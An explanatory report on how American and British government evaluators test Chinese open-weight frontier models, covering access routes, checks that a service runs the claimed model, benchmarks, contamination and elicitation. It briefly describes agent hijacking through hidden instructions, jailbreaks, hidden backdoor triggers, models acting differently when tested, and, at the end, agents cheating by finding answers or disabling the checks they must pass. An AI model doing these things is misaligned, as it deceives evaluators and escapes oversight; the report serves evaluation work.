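# How government evaluators should test frontier models built under rival jurisdictions

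## Which governments test foreign models, and why it is hard

Several governments employ specialists to test frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, for abilities and weaknesses relevant to national security. The company that built the model usually helps. Since September 2025, the US government has also published tests of models built in China, which it treats as an adversary in AI, and the British government has since published some too. The models come from three companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models). The testers have mostly worked without these companies' help, which limits what they can find out.

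### The evaluators and their mandates

The American evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would reform the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and make it industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI.

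In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI then took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but its evaluations of Chinese models so far were published under the older name. Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre in about April 2026, and by October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a story in The Information summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

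Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI the job of testing Chinese frontier models. CAISI says the plan requires it to publish these evaluations and to assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and the "potential security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence" that might come from using an adversary's systems. According to its current website, CAISI's tasks include looking for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior," guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, and ensuring US dominance of international standards. Because the same office promotes American technology and evaluates its Chinese rivals, there is good reason to examine its methods as closely as its main findings.

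The British evaluator is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. UK AISI tests Chinese models for a different reason. It wants to know how soon abilities now found only in the best restricted models will appear in models that anyone can download, because network defenders have until then to prepare. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it chose two models that, when released, were candidates for the downloadable model with the strongest hacking ability. Both were Chinese, but nationality was not part of the criterion.

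Other countries have begun similar work. On 30 October 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test of GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code, according to a news report in 日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). China also has its own evaluators.

### Weights, benchmarks, scaffolds and safeguards

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, and everyone else sends requests through an interface that the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. All the Chinese models that CAISI and UK AISI have reported on are open-weight, although Moonshot and Z.ai have lately offered models as a service some days or weeks before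 publishing the weights.

An evaluator with the weights can run the model on its own machines (self-hosting). No data goes back to the developer, and the developer cannot alter the model during the test.

Most tests use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. One of CAISI's benchmarks, CTF-Archive, has 285 difficult hacking puzzles, and a model's score is the percentage it solves. A public benchmark's questions may have ended up in a model's training data and inflated its score, a problem known as contamination. Evaluators therefore also use private, or held-out, benchmarks. In CAISI's PortBench, for example, the model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden test cases check the result. UK AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack from end to end. One of them, "The Last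 Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

A model by itself only produces text. To attack a network or repair a program, it needs a scaffold, which is software that passes its commands to tools, returns the results and repeats the cycle until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Evaluators measure the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A score therefore reflects the model, scaffold and budget together. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a popular test of software repair, tend to be lower than other people's, and attributes this to differences in instructions, scaffold and budget. The effort to choose these well is called elicitation, and an evaluator who does it badly will underrate the model.

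Safeguards come in two kinds. A model-level safeguard is refusal behaviour that the developer trains into the weights, so every copy includes it. A system-level safeguard is a filter or monitor added by whoever serves the model, such as a second program that blocks requests about biological weapons. Publishing the weights weakens both, because people who download the model don't have to add a filter and can often reverse the refusal training. UK AISI adds that a developer cannot withdraw a model once copies are circulating.

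### What cooperation provides

CAISI and UK AISI both depend on developers' consent, and neither is a regulator. CAISI works through voluntary agreements. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to the online reference entry *US AI Safety Institute*. UK AISI advertises "priority access to top models" and has a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind.

Evaluators can get this access before a model is deployed. The publications that NIST lists for the centre include a joint American and British test of this kind. Cooperation can also give the evaluator a version of the model that ordinary customers never get. To compare GLM-5.2 with American models, CAISI ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Anthropic had given Mythos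 Preview only to trusted cyber defenders, as its researchers explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

CAISI had nothing comparable from Z.ai. Its report on GLM-5.2 draws on CAISI's own tests and the results that Z.ai had already published. A Chinese developer would probably hold back for several reasons. CAISI has no authority over it and describes its products as an adversary's, and American officials have used CAISI's findings to argue against relying on those products. CAISI also develops its tests in coordination with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. A Chinese company that gave it an early or unfiltered model would presumably have to justify doing so at home. An American company would be in much the same position if a Chinese state laboratory asked it for such a model.

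The obstacle is more political than technical, since Chinese developers already stage their releases. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for about two weeks to complete security assessments. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it would first share the model with launch partners it chose. A foreign government's evaluator could in principle be one of them.

Without such an arrangement, the evaluator usually has to wait for the weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July, and NIST (2026) published it on 17 July, a month after the weights became public. The evaluators moved faster with Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July with the weights to follow by 27 July. The joint report by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) appeared on 23 July, before that deadline. But "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" limited the evaluators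 to some of their cyber tests, and their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks. They labelled the results preliminary.

Open weights make up for some of this. An evaluator that has them can repeat a test as often as it likes and can inspect or modify the model's internals, which developers of closed models seldom allow. But the weights come without the training data or any account of what the developer tested before release.

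Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for specific models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for only 31 of them (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Nine of the 31 had such a result at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

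These figures cover only published results, and the companies may have run tests that they kept private. The count also gives every release since 2021 the same weight, so it is a poor guide to the few frontier models that worry governments most. Showing that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones would require the same count for American releases. Still, most Chinese models have no published safety result from the developer for a customer or foreign government to check, so an outside test may be the only evidence available.

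### Four questions, and who has asked them

CAISI's mandate can be boiled down to four questions about a foreign model:

- What can it do?
- Whose politics does it carry? It may refuse to discuss certain subjects, or repeat a government's account of them.
- How easily can someone subvert it? A user may get past its refusals with a specially designed prompt, called a jailbreak. An outsider may take over an agent by hiding instructions in the emails or documents it reads, which is agent hijacking.
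- Does it hide something? A model could contain a hidden trigger, an input that switches on behaviour it does not otherwise show, or it could behave differently when it recognises a test.

CAISI also reports on cost and adoption, which matter to trade policy but are facts about the market.

The first American evaluation covered three DeepSeek models. CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 (CAISI, 2026). Its most recent evaluation of a Chinese model on NIST's list, as of early December 2026, is of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues, whose employer competes with Z.ai, date that evaluation to 17 September. The latest British evaluation of a Chinese model is UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

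| Published | Evaluator | Model | Access | Domains covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Open weights | Capability, cost, agent hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives, adoption |
| December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Open weights | Capability, political censorship, adoption |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open weights | Capability |
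| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open weights, without using the developers' own services | Cyber capability, cost |
| 17 July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Open weights, self-hosted on CAISI's cloud servers | General and cyber capability, agent hijacking, safeguards against cyber and biological misuse |
| 23 July 2026 | UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3 | Hosted model, before the weights were due | Cyber capability, with a short finding on safeguards |
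| 17 September 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Open weights | Cyber capability |
| 8 December 2026 | UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open weights, public since November | Cyber capability |

All of these evaluations cover capability, and the later ones cover little else. The first two also covered politics, but none published since July 2026 has, including the GLM-5.2 report, which is otherwise the most detailed of the recent ones. A company choosing a model for a news service could learn from that report how GLM-5.2 handles a hijacked calendar entry, but not how it answers a question about Taiwan.

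The evaluators examined resistance to subversion in full twice, for the DeepSeek models of 2025 and for GLM-5.2. For Kimi K3, they recorded only that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks they assigned.

The narrowing towards cyber capability probably reflects urgency. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured, and an evaluator with only a few weeks to test a new model will start with whatever seems most dangerous. That choice is defensible, but a short report doesn't show that a model is safe in the areas the report omits.

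The fourth question has received the least attention. CAISI's mandate names backdoors, but the findings it announced on DeepSeek in 2025 don't mention them, and its GLM-5.2 report has no section on hidden triggers. Tests of hacking ability are not designed to find backdoors.

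## Getting hold of the model and confirming what it is

An evaluator can get access to a foreign model in four ways. It can run downloaded weights, rent the model from another company that hosts it, use the developer's own service, or test a preview before the weights are public. The choice determines how much the evaluator sees, how much the developer learns about the tests, and which users the results apply to.

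| Route | What the evaluator sees | What the developer learns | Whom the results describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted weights | Answers, word probabilities and the model's internals | Nothing | People who run the same weights without added filters |
| Third-party host | Answers, sometimes word probabilities | Nothing directly, but the host sees every question | That host's customers |
| Developer's own service | Answers, after any filters and hidden instructions | Every question, and perhaps who is asking | Users of that service |
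| Preview before release | Usually answers only | Every question, if the developer runs the preview | Later users, if the model doesn't change before release |

### How CAISI set up GLM-5.2

CAISI self-hosts Chinese models when it can, and UK AISI has also avoided the developers' own services. A good reason to self-host is to keep test questions secret. If an evaluator sends a private benchmark such as PortBench to a developer's server, the company can store the questions and train its next model on them, and the evaluator may never find out.

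CAISI downloaded the weights for GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. It then had to choose between the uncompressed model, which stores each weight as a 16-bit number (FP16), and a compressed version that uses 8 bits (FP8). This kind of compression, called quantization, roughly halves the memory needed but rounds the numbers, so some answers may change.

CAISI chose FP8 because Z.ai seemed to be serving that version to its own users. The evidence was rather thin, since it was a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. But the reasoning is sound, because testing the FP16 version might have measured a slightly better model than Z.ai's customers get. Evaluators don't always have this choice. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's official description of the model, lists 4-bit weights, and Moonshot trained the model with that compression in mind.

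CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. These cover the length of text the model can handle, the randomness of its word choice (its temperature), the standing instructions it receives (its system prompt) and the amount of reasoning it does before answering. For the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without this prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower, so an evaluator who hadn't read Z.ai's documentation would have underestimated the model.

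Finally, CAISI checked its installation by reproducing Z.ai's published results on GPQA-Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition). For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI had reproduced only the GPQA-Diamond result.

This check works because most installation faults make a model worse at many kinds of task. If the evaluator formats the prompts wrongly, compresses the model badly or cuts off its reasoning too early, the model will probably do worse at science and mathematics than its developer reported. Small faults could still go unnoticed. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond in CAISI's test, with a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, so a fault that lowered the score by two or three points might look like chance.

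Evaluators also can't tell from a matching score which version of a model is running. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared FP8 versions of five models with the originals. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2-72B scored 82.2% at full precision and 82.0% in FP8, while Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and 77.8%. This supports CAISI's view that compression did little harm, although the smallest Llama model in the study lost about five points on a mathematics test.

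The larger gap in the check is behaviour that science questions don't test. A developer's app may block certain subjects or include hidden instructions about how to discuss them, and neither would change an answer about chemistry. CAISI's copy of GLM-5.2 could therefore match Z.ai's published scores exactly while Z.ai's app handled a question about Taiwan, or a request for malicious code, differently from the copy. CAISI warns that tests of the hosted versions might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. It couldn't have extended the check to those areas, because Z.ai had published no results on them to reproduce.

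### Using someone else's copy

An evaluator can avoid the expense of running a very large model by renting it from a third-party host. The test questions then go to the host instead of the developer, and a government can choose a domestic host and limit by contract what the host may keep. But the evaluator has to trust the host to run the right model with sensible settings.

Evaluators can observe a developer's filters and hidden instructions only on the developer's own service. An evaluator who wants to know what the public experiences in DeepSeek's or Z.ai's app has to use that app, and the developer can read everything the evaluator types. It would be sensible to keep private questions for the self-hosted copy and send the service only questions that are already public or that the evaluator is willing to disclose.

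Buying access through ordinary accounts and wording the questions like normal traffic would also help. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could recognise known benchmark questions and send them to the genuine model, while giving everyone else a cheaper one. A developer could use the same method to show a foreign government a better-behaved model than the public gets.

### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

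Until evaluators can host a model themselves, their access can depend on the developer's computing capacity. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, before it could be self-hosted, and within days stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

UK AISI and CAISI did not explain how the hosting arrangement limited them to some of their cyber tests. A shortage of capacity may have contributed, or the evaluators may have been unwilling to send some private tests to an outside server. They ran ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. They also made ten attempts at "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network.

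The evaluators estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability using only ExploitBench, and the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models. The true uncertainty is probably larger still, since a model may be better or worse at exploiting browser flaws than at other kinds of hacking. The evaluators updated the page on 12 August, more than two weeks after the weights were due, but the estimate still used only ExploitBench.

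Testing an agent on an outside server also reveals more to the host than asking it exam questions does. Because the scaffold returns every result to the model, the host receives a running account of the test environment. For the range "The Last Ones", that would include much of what the model discovered about the network and the route through it. The evaluators have not said who hosted Kimi K3 for them. If it was Moonshot or one of its partners, the range may now be less private.

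A preview may also differ from the model the developer later releases. The best remedy is to test the published weights. UK AISI planned to do this with Kimi K3, on the same basis as the other open-weight models it tests. An easier precaution is to save the preview's answers to a fixed set of harmless questions and compare them with answers from the published weights.

### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

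Such comparisons are hard because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so two identical copies will answer the same question differently. Cai and colleagues tried removing the randomness, then compared answers from commercial services with answers from their own copies of two models. Across 100 questions, the answers never matched exactly, probably because the hardware and software differed.

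The evaluator therefore has to compare whole distributions of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out a method for doing this. The evaluator collects several answers to each prompt from the service, and as many from weights that it trusts. It measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same character. It then calculates

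$$D = \overline{k(a,a')} + \overline{k(b,b')} - 2\,\overline{k(a,b)}$$

where *k* is the number of matching positions, *a* and *a′* are two answers from the trusted weights, and *b* and *b′* are two answers from the service. The bar means an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt.

If both sources run the same model in the same way, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do, and *D* is close to zero. If answers from the same source match at 20 positions on average, but answers from different sources match at only 14, *D* is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14), or 12.

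To decide whether 12 is too large, the evaluator repeatedly draws two batches of answers from the trusted weights and calculates *D* between them, which shows how much *D* varies by chance. If the service's *D* is larger than 95% of these chance values, the evaluator rejects the match. An honest service that runs the model in exactly the same way will still fail this test about one time in 20.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the method had a median detection rate of 77.4% for versions of a model that were compressed or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that identifies AI text). It detected every swap between model families.

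Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven failed. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A failed test shows a difference but not its cause, so this result doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model.

A provider can hide a substitution by mixing the substitute's answers with genuine ones. Cai and colleagues found that when a compressed copy supplied only 20% of the answers, the test did no better than chance. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, tried to make audits more sensitive and harder for providers to detect. They take prompts from real conversations and send each one to the service only once. For every prompt, they also draw 100 answers from the trusted weights and rank the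 service's answer among them by how predictable its words are to the trusted model. If the service runs the same model, the ranks will spread evenly, so bunching indicates a difference.

This method reliably detected hidden instructions meant to jailbreak a model, but it nearly always missed 8-bit versions of two small models. CAISI would probably have struggled to use such a test to confirm that Z.ai serves GLM-5.2 in FP8.

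False alarms are just as serious a problem. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed the system prompts of five models but not their weights. The method of Gao and colleagues wrongly rejected the match in 10 of 15 trials, and that of Zhu and colleagues did so in 8. For three of the models, a system prompt of one blank space was enough to cause a false alarm with the older method. Real services often make such changes. Of 75 that Wang and colleagues examined on OpenRouter, 44% departed from the model's official prompt format, some by adding hidden instructions.

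Wang and colleagues therefore look at actions instead of text. They offer the model several tools that do the same job, such as calendar programs with different names, and record which one it picks. Models acquire stable preferences in training, and a system prompt seldom changes them. The method gave one false alarm in the same 15 trials and distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, using 1,000 requests per service. It can still miss a service that mixes models. In one experiment, a service passed while sending 60% of requests to a cheaper model.

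*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses only text but allows for differences between honest hosts, such as temperature, repetition penalties and default instructions. It first calculates how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model. It then adjusts one temperature setting to remove any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain very unlikely. It sets the limit on that count by running the genuine model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

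The method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 services that the researchers judged honest from documentation and brief checks. When a service swapped a tenth of its answers, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, using 200 requests. When Mei and colleagues made the same allowance for honest variation in their versions of the two older tests, neither detected substitution at that rate.

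In one test, the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B and the substitute was the previous release, served on its developer's platform. On long answers, the method caught the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the older model supplied a quarter of the answers. An audit of a developer's own service might therefore miss that the developer was quietly sending some requests to an older release.

Later work has made audits cheaper and extended them to more kinds of service. The method in Miao (2026), *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, needs 250 requests and compares the answers with a stored record of the genuine model's behaviour. Miao reports high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models. An evaluator could adapt this method to a preview like Kimi K3's by storing the preview's answers and testing the weights against them later. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese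 company Tencent, have also released an open-source tool, described in *Ventor-QTest*, for auditing companies that host open-weight models.

Closed-weight models need auditing too when an evaluator can reach them only through resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 services from unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Two services sold as GPT-5 had response patterns resembling those of GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3. A government that bought access this way might publish an evaluation of the wrong country's model.

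An evaluator should choose its test according to what it wants to learn. A hidden system prompt is mostly a nuisance in a capability test, but it may be what the evaluator is looking for in a test of political behaviour or safeguards. The evaluator could use tool choices to check that the service runs the expected weights, then compare the service's answers on sensitive subjects with those of a self-hosted copy. If the tool choices match but the answers don't, the difference probably comes from something the service has added. This comparison would fill part of the gap left by CAISI's reproduction check.

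Providers could make these checks easier by sharing more information. Cai and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to each word are much better evidence of its identity than text alone, but many services withhold them. A provider could also share the random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. The evaluator could then repeat the calculation almost exactly instead of comparing distributions, as *DiFR* (2025) explains.

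The most robust option in Cai and colleagues' review is a secure area of the processor that can certify which model is running. It slowed their test server by less than 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once. But the evaluator has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a Chinese government evaluator may not trust Nvidia, the American company that made the chip in their test.

### Unequal access to domestic and foreign models

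In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI ran the capability tests with the American models' system-level safeguards switched off. The downloaded Chinese models had none, and CAISI left every model's trained refusals in place, so the comparison was fairly even in this respect. For the safeguard tests, CAISI switched the American models' system-level safeguards back on and added none to the Chinese models. These tests fairly represent self-hosted use of the Chinese models, but they don't show how well Z.ai protects its own service.

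CAISI and UK AISI know less about how to get the best performance from a foreign model than from a domestic one whose developer helps them. UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it didn't tune its set-up for them. The published evaluations don't show how much a developer's help would have changed the results.

Without the Chinese companies' training data, foreign evaluators can only infer whether a model was trained on a benchmark. They also can't test unreleased Chinese models. CAISI's comparison for GLM-5.2 included Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, but only published Chinese models. If Chinese companies were holding back stronger models, the comparison would overstate the American lead.

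The way CAISI accesses models may give American companies a less obvious advantage. CAISI runs Chinese models on its own servers but reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's through cloud services. When it tests them all on a private benchmark such as PortBench, the questions leave its control only in the American tests. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 does not describe what the companies may record or keep. If they could train on the questions, the benchmark would gradually come to favour American models. CAISI could largely resolve this by forbidding the companies to keep its questions and publishing the terms.

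## Checking what the developer says the model can do

Developers tend to announce a model with broad claims, such as that it rivals the best closed models. To check such a claim, an evaluator first restates it as a comparison with specific models on specific tasks, then reruns the developer's benchmarks, adds held-out tests, and gives every model the same scaffold and budget. With some changes, the procedure also works when a developer claims to have made a model less capable.

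### From a claim to a fair comparison

Z.ai said that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and that it fell roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when all three used a similar number of tokens. These claims are specific enough to check. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but on PortBench, its private software test, it found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, an older model than the two Z.ai named. A public test, SWE-Bench Verified, would have given less clear evidence of a gap, since GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.6 had scored 79% in an earlier CAISI evaluation.

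Once the evaluator has reproduced the developer's scores, any remaining dispute is about what they mean. The developer's comparison with its rivals needs a separate check, because the scores may come from tests run under different conditions. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, and that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. But Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) points out that Moonshot ran its own model mostly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and took its rivals' scores partly from public leaderboards and other companies' documents. The 0.7-point difference therefore means little.

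CAISI runs most of its agent tests with one simple scaffold and limits each attempt by weighted tokens:

$$\text{weighted tokens} = \text{output} + 0.23 \times \text{unique input} + 0.02 \times \text{total input}$$

The formula separates unique from total input because an agent rereads the record of its work at every step. Suppose a model writes 300,000 tokens and reads 200,000 unique input tokens, or 10 million counting repeats. Its weighted total is 300,000 + 46,000 + 200,000, or 546,000. This is within CAISI's 1 million limit for PortBench and for CTF-Archive's hacking puzzles, but over its 500,000 limit for SWE-Bench Verified.

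An equal token budget still favours some models over others, because a model that reasons at length before each action gets fewer actions out of the same number of tokens. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) limits turns instead, counting one round of thinking and one use of a tool as a turn. It argues that a spending limit penalises models with high prices and a time limit penalises models on slow servers. In a similar benchmark with a two-hour limit, some models got about eight times as many turns as others. But a turn limit is also biased, because it doesn't restrict how long a model reasons before acting. The best solution is probably to publish scores at several budgets, so that readers can see whether the ranking changes.

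### DeepSeek V4 Pro on public and private tests

By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI put it closer to GPT-5, a considerably older model. CAISI had committed in advance to nine benchmarks, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
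|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | Public | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 32 (estimated from a subset) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
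| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Private | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46 | No result | 63 | 79 |

DeepSeek claimed that V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the table has no scores for the full GPT-5.4. Against Opus 4.6, V4 Pro was ahead or within a point on all five science and mathematics tests and behind on the other four. It trailed by 16 points on PortBench, a private software test. CAISI later gave V4 Pro's PortBench score a standard error of 5.4 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap. V4 Pro also trailed GPT-5.5, which DeepSeek had not claimed to match, by 34 points on PortBench and 6 points on the public science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

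CAISI also published a chart that sets DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside a group of CAISI's own on which V4 Pro lagged. CAISI had fixed the full suite in advance, but it chose that group based on the results, so the contrast looks starker than in the full table. DeepSeek's claim holds for science and mathematics questions but, at least under CAISI's conditions, fails for hacking, abstract puzzles and the longer software tasks.

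#### Was it contamination?

One possible explanation is contamination. All three mathematics contests predate V4 Pro, so their questions and answers could have been in its training data.

CAISI's results fit this explanation but don't establish it. PortBench differs from GPQA-Diamond in more than secrecy, since PortBench tests whether an agent can rewrite a whole program and GPQA-Diamond is a set of multiple-choice questions. SWE-Bench Verified is a better comparison for PortBench because it also tests software work. DeepSeek was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and 34 points behind on PortBench, which looks suspicious. But DeepSeek was also 39 points behind on CTF-Archive, and secrecy can't explain that gap because CTF-Archive is public.

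GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, had a pattern of scores much like DeepSeek V4 Pro's. It was close to GPT-5.5 on most of the public tests and far behind on PortBench and CTF-Archive. A simpler explanation may be that both models are weaker than GPT-5.5 in ways that the easier tests no longer reveal. When the best models score 96–100%, a weaker model can't be far behind. The gap is clearer when we count mistakes instead of correct answers. DeepSeek made more than twice as many mistakes as GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, and failed about two and a half times as many of the hidden checks on PortBench.

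A developer can also tune a model to public tests without training on the questions. It might train on very similar exercises, or choose the version of the model that scores best. The result would look much like contamination from outside. To tell either from a general weakness, an evaluator needs new questions that closely match the old ones in type and difficulty. A mathematics contest held after the model's release would be a good source, and anyone could repeat the test. If a model scored 97% on the old contest and 80% on an equally hard new one, while its rivals' scores stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that it had benefited from the old questions.

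Weaker agent skill probably explains some of the gap too. PortBench and CTF-Archive both require an agent to keep track of a long task, notice its own mistakes and recover from them. UK AISI found a similar pattern with GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on a long simulated attack. UK AISI cautions that it has few long tests, and that a model may stall because it lacks either the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a plan. Agent skill can't fully explain DeepSeek's gap, however, because the model also scored 17 points below Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2, which is a set of abstract puzzles.

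Keeping PortBench's questions private stops a developer from training on them directly, but the command-line tools in the test might already have public versions in other languages, which a model could have learned. CAISI said in May 2026 that it would publish a detailed description of the test later. Until it does, outsiders can't judge how much the test depends on knowledge of those versions, and DeepSeek can't check its own score.

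### How much the set-up changes the score

The remaining explanation is that the evaluator didn't elicit the model's best performance, which can change its ranking. The five models in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report differed by less than 4 points on each of the three mathematics contests, so the 5–10% that GLM-5.2 lost without Z.ai's prompt would have put it last on all three.

The effect of a scaffold can be smaller. On the very hard tasks in Lee and Brumley's tests, the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of scaffold. They ran their models under a uniform scaffold, then with coaching during the task, and then with the model company's own command-line program. GPT-5.5 built a complete attack on one of 41 flaws with OpenAI's program and on none with the uniform scaffold, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview built complete attacks on 18 with the uniform scaffold. Coaching helped some models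 and hindered others.

UK AISI checked the effect of its token limit on the short hacking tasks by raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, using a larger set of 96 tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. This supports AISI's view that its set-up only slightly underestimates the open-weight models, although a higher limit can't correct a poor prompt or scaffold.

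For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used the developer's recommended settings and maximum reasoning, but it didn't publish results for any other scaffold. Better elicitation could plausibly account for part of the 16-point gap with Opus 4.6 on PortBench, but it would be surprising if it closed the 34-point gap with GPT-5.5. CAISI could find out by running each agent test twice, once with the common scaffold and once with the developer's recommended one. The first run would compare the models under equal conditions, and the second would come closer to each model's best performance.

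Evaluators can draw firmer conclusions from a model's successes than from its failures. If a model completes a difficult task without cheating, it has the ability, even if the test was set up clumsily. If it fails, the evaluator may have used the wrong prompt. Reports should therefore be more cautious about low scores than high ones, especially for foreign models whose developers haven't helped with the testing.

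### When an agent cheats

Agents sometimes get a high score without doing what the test is meant to measure. In a November 2025 article for NIST, Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman of CAISI described two kinds of this cheating, which they found by using an AI tool to search the records of earlier tests. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer during the test, for instance by looking up a published walkthrough. This can happen even if the test is newer than the model's training data. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic marking without solving the problem, for instance by disabling the check its program was supposed to pass.

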